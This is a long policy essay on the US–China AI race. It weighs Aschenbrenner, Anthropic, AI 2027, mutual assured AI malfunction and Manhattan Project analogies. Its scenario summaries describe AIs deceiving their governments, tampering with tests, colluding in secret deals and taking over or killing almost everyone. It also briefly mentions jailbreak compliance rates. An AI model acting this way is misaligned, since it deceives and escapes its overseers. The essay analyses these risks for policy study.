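Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate decisive advantage. A US-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest and roughly equal in size to the coalition's forces, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

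By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead is worth only about five years, so Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months could be decisive needs another mechanism. He offers a few, such as hacking good enough to shut down an opponent's forces before anyone has built new weapons. The officials in *AI 2027* have the same idea. A short lead matters so much in that story because of what AI might do to computers, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about that.

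Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find submarines, send tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and mass-produce interceptors. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Neither side can test its claim yet, but a country needs only a few surviving warheads to do great damage to an attacker, so the burden of proof seems to lie with those who expect total dominance.

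### Where the essays and the stories disagree

The essays are somewhat more optimistic about alignment than the stories. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He suggests that the US might have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. The takeover story *AI 2027* is more hopeful by this measure, since in its slowdown ending OpenBrain needs only about three months to build a model it can trust.

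Anthropic's paper is harder to compare because the safety failings it describes mostly involve misuse. For example, when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That is a good reason to worry about who might use a Chinese model, but it isn't evidence of whether an American superintelligence would obey Americans.

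The essays and stories disagree more about what people would do with a lead. Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety work. He thinks a country only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race as fast as it could, as OpenBrain does. But OpenBrain's leaders also refuse to stop when they are three months ahead and China is asking for a deal. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, since three months is far less than two years. But CAISI estimated that the real gap in April 2026 was about eight months, and he has no argument that eight months is enough.

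In Anthropic's favourable scenario, America's lead is 12 to 24 months *and growing*, which means America is giving up little of it. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, but nobody in the scenario slows down to use it. Amodei proposed doing so four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The May paper by itself is a plan for getting ahead, with little about what to do once ahead.

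The texts also differ over whether China would make a deal. Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful". He says arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. A ban on all warheads would be much less stable, because a few secret ones would then matter enormously. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness, since a few months of secret work might be decisive. He would therefore wait until America was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who may build such AI.

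In *AI 2027*, China makes an offer but the Americans turn it down, so the story supports only half of this plan. Stafford and Trager's model of a technology pact also suggests that too large a gap can prevent a deal. Anthropic still expects talks with China to go best when America has a large advantage, but gives little support for this claim. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith. The accusation seems fair for the claim about talks, but less so for Anthropic's argument about chips, which includes figures.

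### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to reason much as OpenBrain's committee does. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, and they warn there that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think voluntary pauses can change this.

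*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a form of deterrence it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could corrupt its training runs through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its datacentres. Rivals have a motive whether or not they expect the AI to be aligned, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one would let its owner threaten everyone else. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

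Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that this already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build datacentres far from cities, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

If MAIM worked, the committee in *AI 2027* could let OpenBrain pause for three months, because the US could threaten to disable DeepCent's datacentres if China used the time to pull ahead. The committee discusses sabotage but considers it extreme.

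One difficulty with MAIM is timing. It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, an event unlikely to go unnoticed. Under MAIM, a country has to respond before its rival's dangerous AI exists, so it must find the project in time and judge that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves class setting such thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear criteria for success. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are often wrong.

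Sabotage might also do too little damage. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a year of American cyberattacks, together with China's precautions against them, slows DeepCent by 40%. The figure is invented, but it illustrates the problem. A slowdown of that size would buy a worried government some time, but it probably wouldn't deter a government that expected to rule the world.

Bombing a datacentre would be more effective, but the threat is hard to believe. Rendall and his co-authors can't easily imagine China or the US going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They cite, among other work, Wildeford and Delaney's post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One of the precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* also supports their doubts. The US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China had no bomb to retaliate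 with, but decided against it.

But a threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. The US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then it might be too late for sabotage. MAIM convincingly describes what frightened governments would be tempted to do, but OpenBrain's committee would be taking a serious risk by relying on it during a pause.

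### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want to race and argue that those premises make racing a mistake. The premises are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The first premise holds only if military capability jumps suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and if the new capability overcomes nuclear deterrence.

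From these premises they derive three dangers, beginning with war. If China believes that an American project will destroy its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, would hardly reassure Beijing. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

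- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then America has nobody to race against.
- America might conceal how far it has got. But a project that needs so much power, construction and staff would be very hard to hide.
- China might think it can win, and so hold off. But then the race is too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

Better security creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

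The argument is weakest where it assumes that a government either understands superintelligence or doesn't. A government could believe in superintelligence enough to spend billions of dollars on it, but not enough to attack a nuclear power. Countries could then race without going to war, at least until the evidence became overwhelming.

Aschenbrenner accepts that there would be "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. His best answer is to offer China a deal that would give it a better option than attacking. But he would make the offer when China could see that it was losing, which is also when it would have the most to fear. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without consequences.

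The second danger is losing control of the AI. The damage would be enormous, because an AI that can defeat a superpower can also defeat the country that built it. This follows directly from the racers' premise that AI can give a country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise makes loss of control more likely as well as more serious, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, and methods that control one model may fail on a vastly more capable one soon afterwards. Their argument that it is more likely is plausible, but depends on how much AI can speed up safety research.

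Supporters of a lead can reply that this is exactly why they want one, and that abstaining may not be safe even if racing is dangerous. The reply is strong in Katzke and Futerman's own example, where America accepts the risk of losing control because it fears that China will build superintelligence instead. The second step therefore gives a further reason against racing, but can't show that the risk is too high.

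The third danger is the concentration of power. Whoever controls the superintelligence has the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a race encourages them to build it quickly and in secret. The usual reply is that a Chinese victory would be worse. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that could last forever. These are good reasons to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but AI would also free an American leader from depending on other people.

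A country must avoid all three dangers to get the victory it wants. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and the dangers were independent, its chance of avoiding all of them would be about 51%.

Katzke and Futerman therefore want both countries to hold back. Aschenbrenner raises the strongest objection, that cheating would be too tempting. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need huge datacentres that a rival could spot from outside, and that it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. Inspectors could therefore check compliance without learning many other secrets. This may not remain true, because Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

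The trap argument applies best to Aschenbrenner, who fully accepts both premises. It applies only partly to Anthropic, which describes a contest with no end point, because Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic also wants to be ahead while models are building their own successors, and Beijing might find that hard to distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

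### The triple-risk paper

In a paper published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues discuss the risks of war, loss of control, and America losing the race. They argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing, and America might still lose.

Katzke and Futerman's war begins with a deliberate attack on an AI project. Rendall and his co-authors describe other ways a war could start. A weaker nuclear power, afraid of falling behind, might let AI make launch decisions. Or a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its military systems, so that both sides expect to win. These dangers could arise from military AI well short of superintelligence, so the objection that governments may not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to fight over it doesn't apply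 to them.

The paper questions whether the United States, if it won, would want the safety regime that Aschenbrenner expects it to impose. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and, according to the paper, has shown little concern about alignment. This is a fair objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on the winner's priorities, though a later administration might have different ones.

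The most practical proposal is to share safety research with other countries. During the Cold War, the US shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors reason that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to align AI should tell the others. It could do this without a treaty or inspections. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where China's leaders suspect that DeepCent's model is misaligned, a working alignment method from OpenBrain would have been valuable to both countries.

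Unlike a lock on a bomb, however, alignment methods make the technology more useful, because they make an AI more reliable, so sharing them would give away some of America's lead. It would also help China keep control of a superintelligence if China built one first. An official who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as human extinction would see no benefit in that.

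## Do the Manhattan Project and the missile gap support the race story?

Supporters of an AI race often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, while critics often cite the missile gap. This was a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s but turned out not to exist.

### The commission's proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), a chapter of its annual report, recommends that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also recommends that the defence secretary give the things they need a "DX rating", which requires suppliers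 to fill those orders before almost all others. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, and *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) treats the vote as a sign of strong bipartisan consensus on China.

The commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second half is close to superintelligence, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build for America to win the race.

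The evidence of a Chinese race to AGI is thin. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The day the commission's report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The commission did find that China was investing heavily in AI, including for military use, but also that the US led in AI models and total compute, and that the US and like-minded countries led in advanced chips.

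In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, argued that America should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is a defensible way to decide whether to start a project but a bad way to decide whether to continue one, because it is hard to see what would justify relaxing if a lack of evidence doesn't.

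The commission has had other priorities in its later reports. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the commission's top proposal in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft. The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, "from Wafer to Weights".

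The executive branch, however, has kept using the comparisons. President Trump's order on the Genesis Mission likened that programme to the Manhattan Project. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the space race instead, saying that America won it and must now win the AI race too. The paper also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

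### Germany had already given up

The Manhattan Project also began without good evidence about the rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Nobody outside Germany knew what the uranium was for. But Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a government that would surely have used a bomb, so Kuiken's rule would have been a good one in 1939.

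By the time the US began large-scale construction for its atomic bomb project in 1942, the German army had lost interest in nuclear weapons. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how army officials reviewed the research in the winter of 1941–42, decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. German physicists continued on a modest scale, and when the war ended they still hadn't built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

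The Allies sent a scientific intelligence mission, Alsos, into Europe behind their advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that a German colleague had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an American officer it was wonderful that the US wouldn't have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that the US would use such a weapon if it had one.

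Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left that December. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he says he had joined only because he feared a German bomb, so he no longer had a reason to stay. He says many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were worried about their careers. The people in charge asked Rotblat not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example couldn't persuade anyone else.

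The war against Japan complicates the lesson, because the US was still fighting it in 1945. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project had discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. The project continued after its original reason was gone partly because there was now another one. OpenBrain's leaders go through a similar change in *AI 2027*. In October they are afraid of losing the race, and by November they are hoping to win it.

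The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Obsolete reprinted, thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what they would do after they had won, since every other power would want a bomb once they had shown it was possible. He asks the same question of people who expect America to reach AGI a year or two before China. Aschenbrenner would use that lead to offer China a deal. The commission's recommendation doesn't go beyond acquiring AGI.

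The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a country can race at full speed against a rival that isn't racing, and can continue after it finds out. This doesn't mean that starting was a mistake, because the Americans couldn't have known in 1942 what the German army had just decided, and wrongly assuming that Germany wasn't racing might have been far worse.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to America. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop warned of 1,500 by 1963, against 130 American ones.

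These were estimates of what Soviet factories *could* produce, because the US had very little information about what they were producing. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and over the next year they covered most of the places where missiles could be.

| Date | US estimate of Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 missiles in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
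| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs in 1961. In October of that year the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that America was far ahead. It had dozens of ICBMs, nearly a hundred missiles on submarines and about 600 heavy bombers.

Several people and groups had gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the other services did. In June 1961 it thought the joint estimate was too low, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought the Soviets had only a few launchers. The myth also made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, so its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

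The US kept expanding its missile force after its leaders learned there was no missile gap. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately in February 1961 that the gap did not exist. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. The US eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), some White House advisers thought far fewer would be enough, and McNamara agreed with their reasoning but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without a fierce backlash.

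Lovely sees a similar story beginning with AI, and notes that in November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist was warning of a "compute gap". Rendall and colleagues say more generally that in past arms races, groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, and that much of today's lobbying about China comes from technology companies. That is a good reason to examine the companies' claims closely, but a claim isn't false just because the person making it benefits. The "compute gap" also differs from the missile gap in that America has more compute by the usual figures.

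The closest match to the missile gap in *AI 2027* is Agent-5's 2028 warning about Chinese weapons. If the committee makes a mistake in October 2027, it isn't about the size of the gap between the US and China.

The US also corrected its estimate within about four years because ICBM launchers of that period were large, fixed and easy to photograph. Satellites can photograph a datacentre, but the images don't show how capable the AI inside it is. CAISI can test the models that Chinese companies publish, so Washington has better information than it had in 1958, but neither method would reveal the capabilities of a secret model like those in the scenarios.

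### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical evidence for people who fear China. Stalin approved a small project during the war and made it a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

Espionage helped the Soviet bomb project a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their first device was a close copy. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this help they would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so theft saved them perhaps two or three years. They did the rest of the work themselves, and Holloway finds that a shortage of uranium held them back more than a shortage of knowledge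 did. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is fairly similar, with China short of chips instead of uranium.

Another example is China's own Project 596, which the USCC chapter mentions in a passage on Beijing's long habit of large state technology programmes. The project gave China a bomb in 1964, when the country was much poorer than it is today and had gone without Soviet help for a few years. So evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence now, which is a separate question, would be limited comfort to a government planning a pause of several years.

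But the Soviet case is also awkward for supporters of racing. Stalin launched his crash programme in response to America's success, and the American monopoly lasted only four years and didn't bring lasting dominance. The US had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet project or to force the Soviets to accept international control of atomic energy. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage can reply that AI would be different, because a country with one superintelligence could run as many copies as its chips allowed. That may be right, but their case then rests on the properties of AI, and the history of the bomb gives it little support.

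American intelligence did not expect the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb as early as 1949, and within about a decade it had also greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Someone who remembers only the missile gap will be inclined to dismiss warnings about China, and someone who remembers only the Soviet bomb will be inclined to believe all of them.

### Where the comparisons break down

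Kuiken is right that the Manhattan Project relied on contracts with industry, but the government owned the plants, chose the goal and was the only customer. AI companies own their models and sell them to the public. If a government learned that its rival had stopped, it would have to persuade companies to give up revenue as well as a weapon, so an AI project could be even harder to end than the Manhattan Project was.

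Arbel and Tokson add that AI models sit in networked datacentres and are easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified facilities. They are probably right about the average case, though Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working inside a fenced army laboratory.

Knowledge of AI also spreads faster. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about the method, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Hiroshima likewise showed the Soviets that an atomic bomb worked, but they took four years to test their own. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up can make its rivals faster too. They mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced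 chipmaking machines as exceptions, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the hard part is manufacturing. AI depends on both published ideas and scarce chips, so it probably falls in between.

The bomb and the Moon landing each had a clear finish line. Arbel and Tokson see AI as a continuing competition without one, in which a lead brings modest and temporary rewards. On this view the missile race is the better comparison, since each side kept building for decades and neither won. One objection is that AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one. They answer that this would require explosive growth, and that technologies usually show diminishing returns. But missiles couldn't design their successors, so the history of weapons is weak evidence about whether self-improving AI would show diminishing returns too.

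The largest difference is that an AI might act against the people who built it. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races didn't have. When Axios asked Kuiken about this danger, he said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. That is a reasonable preference, but it assumes that one of them would be in control.

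Arbel and Tokson compare deploying an unaligned superintelligence to stockpiling nuclear weapons before working out how to prevent accidents, which they treat as obviously reckless. The US more or less did this. It had over 20,000 nuclear weapons before it began fitting them with permissive action links, which are locks against unauthorized use, in the early 1960s. A country could add the locks later because a bomb without one is dangerous only if a person or an accident sets it off. If a superintelligence didn't want to be corrected, its makers might not be able to fix it after deploying it.

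The Manhattan Project did face one comparably serious warning. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance, even though he still believed at the time that Germany might get the bomb first. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely, and the work went on. He could answer the question fairly quickly because the physics was well understood. OpenBrain's committee has no equivalent calculation for Agent-4. It would have to rely on experiments, and it thinks it has no time for them.

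## How do the scenarios portray China and its AI developers?

*AI 2027* describes DeepCent in far less detail than OpenBrain, even though OpenBrain's committee keeps using Agent-4 because it is afraid of DeepCent. The American characters include a chief executive, a safety team, a whistleblower, an angry Congress and a Vice President running for office. The Chinese characters are a General Secretary, hawks and doves in the party, spies, and some people worried about AI safety. No DeepCent executive is a character, and the Chinese public hardly appears before it protests in 2030.

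The AI Futures Project often describes events in the US at length, then briefly notes that much the same is happening in China. For August 2027, it spends several paragraphs on the mood in Washington before writing that China "comes to many of the same conclusions". After describing how Agent-5 persuades the US military to build up its arms, it adds one sentence saying that the Chinese AIs are making the same argument.

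### What China wants and does

China's aims in the story are mostly defensive. The General Secretary comes to AI reluctantly, and by November 2027 he understands that advanced AI could let the US easily overthrow his government. He never says what he would do with a lead. Party hawks discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. The slowdown ending portrays China less favorably, with an unsupported passing remark that it was "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway".

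In AI 2027, China makes the first move twice, when it begins merging its AI companies and when it steals Agent-2, but OpenBrain always reaches technical advances first. China also asks for a halt early and repeatedly. It approaches American diplomats about arms control in August 2027, joins the calls for a pause in October, and by the end of the year wants a mutual slowdown in both endings, but none of this produces a deal. Some of these requests may be tactical, since Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years turning Americans against AI, and the side that is behind gains most from a pause.

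In AI 2027, even China's doves suggest stealing OpenBrain's weights again in August 2027, perhaps by getting people inside a datacentre. They count as doves because the hawks want action against Taiwan.

### Who in China worries about safety?

In the race ending of AI 2027, Chinese "safetyists" frighten the General Secretary with their arguments about misalignment, which is one of his two reasons for offering a treaty. He acts on the warning, whereas the American President, who was worried about the AIs' loyalty in August, agrees in November to carry on. AI 2027 gives the safetyists only one sentence, however, and doesn't say what evidence they had or whether they worked at DeepCent.

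In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has heard about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but the fix it chooses fails. The AI Futures Project explains that DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning very advanced AI than OpenBrain had in August, but gives no evidence.

At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that their new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China shares the weights. The Chinese understandably suspect a trick. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own datacentres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacentres, since it could have tampered with the tests, and the talks stall. OpenBrain had also let a misaligned model, Agent-4, run its cybersecurity, but it had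 a chance to correct the mistake.

The ending depends on DeepCent failing to align its model. If it had succeeded, two superintelligences loyal to rival governments would have faced each other in 2028, and the US could not have won so neatly. Because the whole ending relies on the claim about DeepCent's expertise, the scenario should argue for that claim rather than assert it in a single clause.

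### DeepCent's AI in the two endings

In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is slightly superhuman by early 2028, and it alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs later propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits goals from both and goes on to kill almost everyone. AI 2027 explains at length how Agent-4 got its goals. It notes in a footnote that the goals of Agent-4's Chinese counterpart may differ somewhat, but omits the details "because it didn't seem important".

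The slowdown ending portrays DeepCent-2 in more detail and less favourably. It wants power, compute and interesting research problems for ever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. In July 2028 it secretly offers OpenBrain's Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space. In return for a few per cent more of them, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet. Safer-4 reports the conversation accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing that they discussed a harmless peace treaty. In 2030, Chinese AIs sabotage the Communist Party's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and most countries end up in a world government under obvious American control.

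The more hopeful of the two endings therefore includes the fall of the Chinese state. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this ending, and says it disagrees with many of the choices in both branches. But a Chinese official could reasonably take the ending as a warning against any treaty that AIs negotiate, and against American offers to test Chinese models.

### Argued, assumed or needed by the plot?

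The AI Futures Project makes the most careful case for portraying China as a follower. By mid-2026 the fictional China has computing power equal to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, twice as much as a year earlier. Of the added H100 equivalents, about 450,000 come from smuggled chips, 800,000 from Huawei chips and 250,000 from legal imports. China must also combine different kinds of chip, which makes training slower and more prone to failure, although the stolen Agent-2 model soon fixes most of these problems.

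They estimate that China is six months behind. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competed with the full version of OpenAI's o1, which had come out only a month before, but they judged the true gap to be wider because OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house for months. CAISI's later estimate of eight months suggests this was sensible. They accept that brilliant Chinese researchers have made up for a shortage of chips in the past, but argue that this will stop working once AIs do all the research. This seems right if the number of AI researchers a country has depends on its chips.

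China's role as the follower depends on a forecast that Washington will tighten its chip controls, which it does twice in the story. The vote on Agent-4 requires only that the two sides be close, not strictly that China be behind. When DeepCent's leaders suspect their model, they feel they can't slow down because they are already losing.

AI 2027 gives some argument for its portrayal of Chinese spying but also exaggerates it somewhat. In the main text, "legions" of Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenBrain for years. A footnote puts the number inside the secret project at "several" and describes them as often coerced, for instance through relatives in China. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the material to make it more engaging, may have added the word "legions". American intelligence agencies also have an espionage network, but it appears only in a footnote about how they would know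 that another theft was coming.

AI 2027 largely assumes a unified Chinese state. China's companies join DeepCent's collective without a visible fight, while their American counterparts have to be bought off. A footnote describes some resistance, with a fifth of new chips going elsewhere at first, partly because some companies don't want to give everything to the national effort. The merger is necessary to the plot because it keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain.

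The biggest assumption is that Chinese leaders think about superintelligence as American leaders do. Both groups conclude in the same month that an intelligence explosion is under way and that a small gap in AI will become a large military gap. The AI Futures Project says its reviewers included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Some of the governance experts may have known China well, but the project doesn't list expertise on China separately.

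Other takeover stories give China the same traits but explain them less. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race", China has a single national project and aims to steal AI technology. Clymer's story places it far behind. In the AI Futures Project's early-2026 scenario, it takes the lead, but only with Agent-4's help. None of the three shows a Chinese company reaching the front through its own research.

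### China as a bargaining party

China has a larger role in the verified deal in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project wrote that scenario as a recommendation, so America makes wise decisions throughout. But according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, rivals such as China "still have to behave in believable ways", and they try to thwart America when it suits them.

China has two reasons to accept the deal. It shares American worries that AI is moving too fast, is disrupting society and might threaten everyone's survival. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The plan doesn't depend on China's good faith. The designers assume that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and they ask how long the agreement would last in that case.

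The General Secretary offers a treaty in *AI 2027* for almost the same reasons. The main change between the two scenarios is that the US President now proposes a deal instead of rejecting one. The portrayal of China is therefore more consistent than it looks, though the same group wrote both scenarios. China's case for a deal would also weaken if its developers caught up, because a tie would no longer be a gain for them and only the shared fear would remain.

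Chinese developers fare better too. Alexander expects companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to keep training separate models under the agreement rather than merge into a single national project. China's paramount leader still runs the country's daily affairs after aligned AIs take control of the nuclear weapons, a far more attractive outcome for Beijing than the 2030 coup.

The plan may offer China too much. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it avoids the hard bargaining by giving China access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Washington would probably refuse those terms. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Friedman argues, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. The AI Futures Project can reply that it deliberately assumed a wise American government,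 but then China's behaviour is believable only in response to an offer that a real president might never make.

### How Chinese writers retold *AI 2027*

A search of Chinese-language news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs found nine items about *AI 2027*, all published in the first few days after its release, from 4 to 7 April 2025. Four of them left out all or almost all of the race with China. The most prominent of these, an article on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline of the scenario with every Chinese element removed, including the theft.

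The other omissions are harder to interpret. One video on Bilibili, a site similar to YouTube, reproduced 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. It left out everything after the first four topics, including the part on China. A blogger on Tencent News left out the US–China rivalry but kept the line about China waking up to AI in mid-2026, and joked that China had surely woken up already.

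Five items did mention the race, some only briefly. The most faithful summary, posted on the site Juejin as "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", covered the theft and even Taiwan. It had 24 views two weeks later. Another blogger, who may not live in China, discussed the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers but used a nickname for the country.

A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, far more than any other item with a known count. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One claimed that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why former employees of the company hated China. Others called the scenario semi-science fiction, or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Some thought the writers misjudged how hard alignment is. At least one took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions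 had held up.

The charge that AI 2027 is biased against China is partly fair. China steals an American AI model, its own AI betrays it, and its government falls in the happier ending. But American leaders refuse the treaties, and an American AI sets out to take over the world. AI 2027 answers part of the charge in footnotes on chips and coerced spies, which few readers of a short summary would see. The AI Futures Project also invited people to write rival scenarios and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

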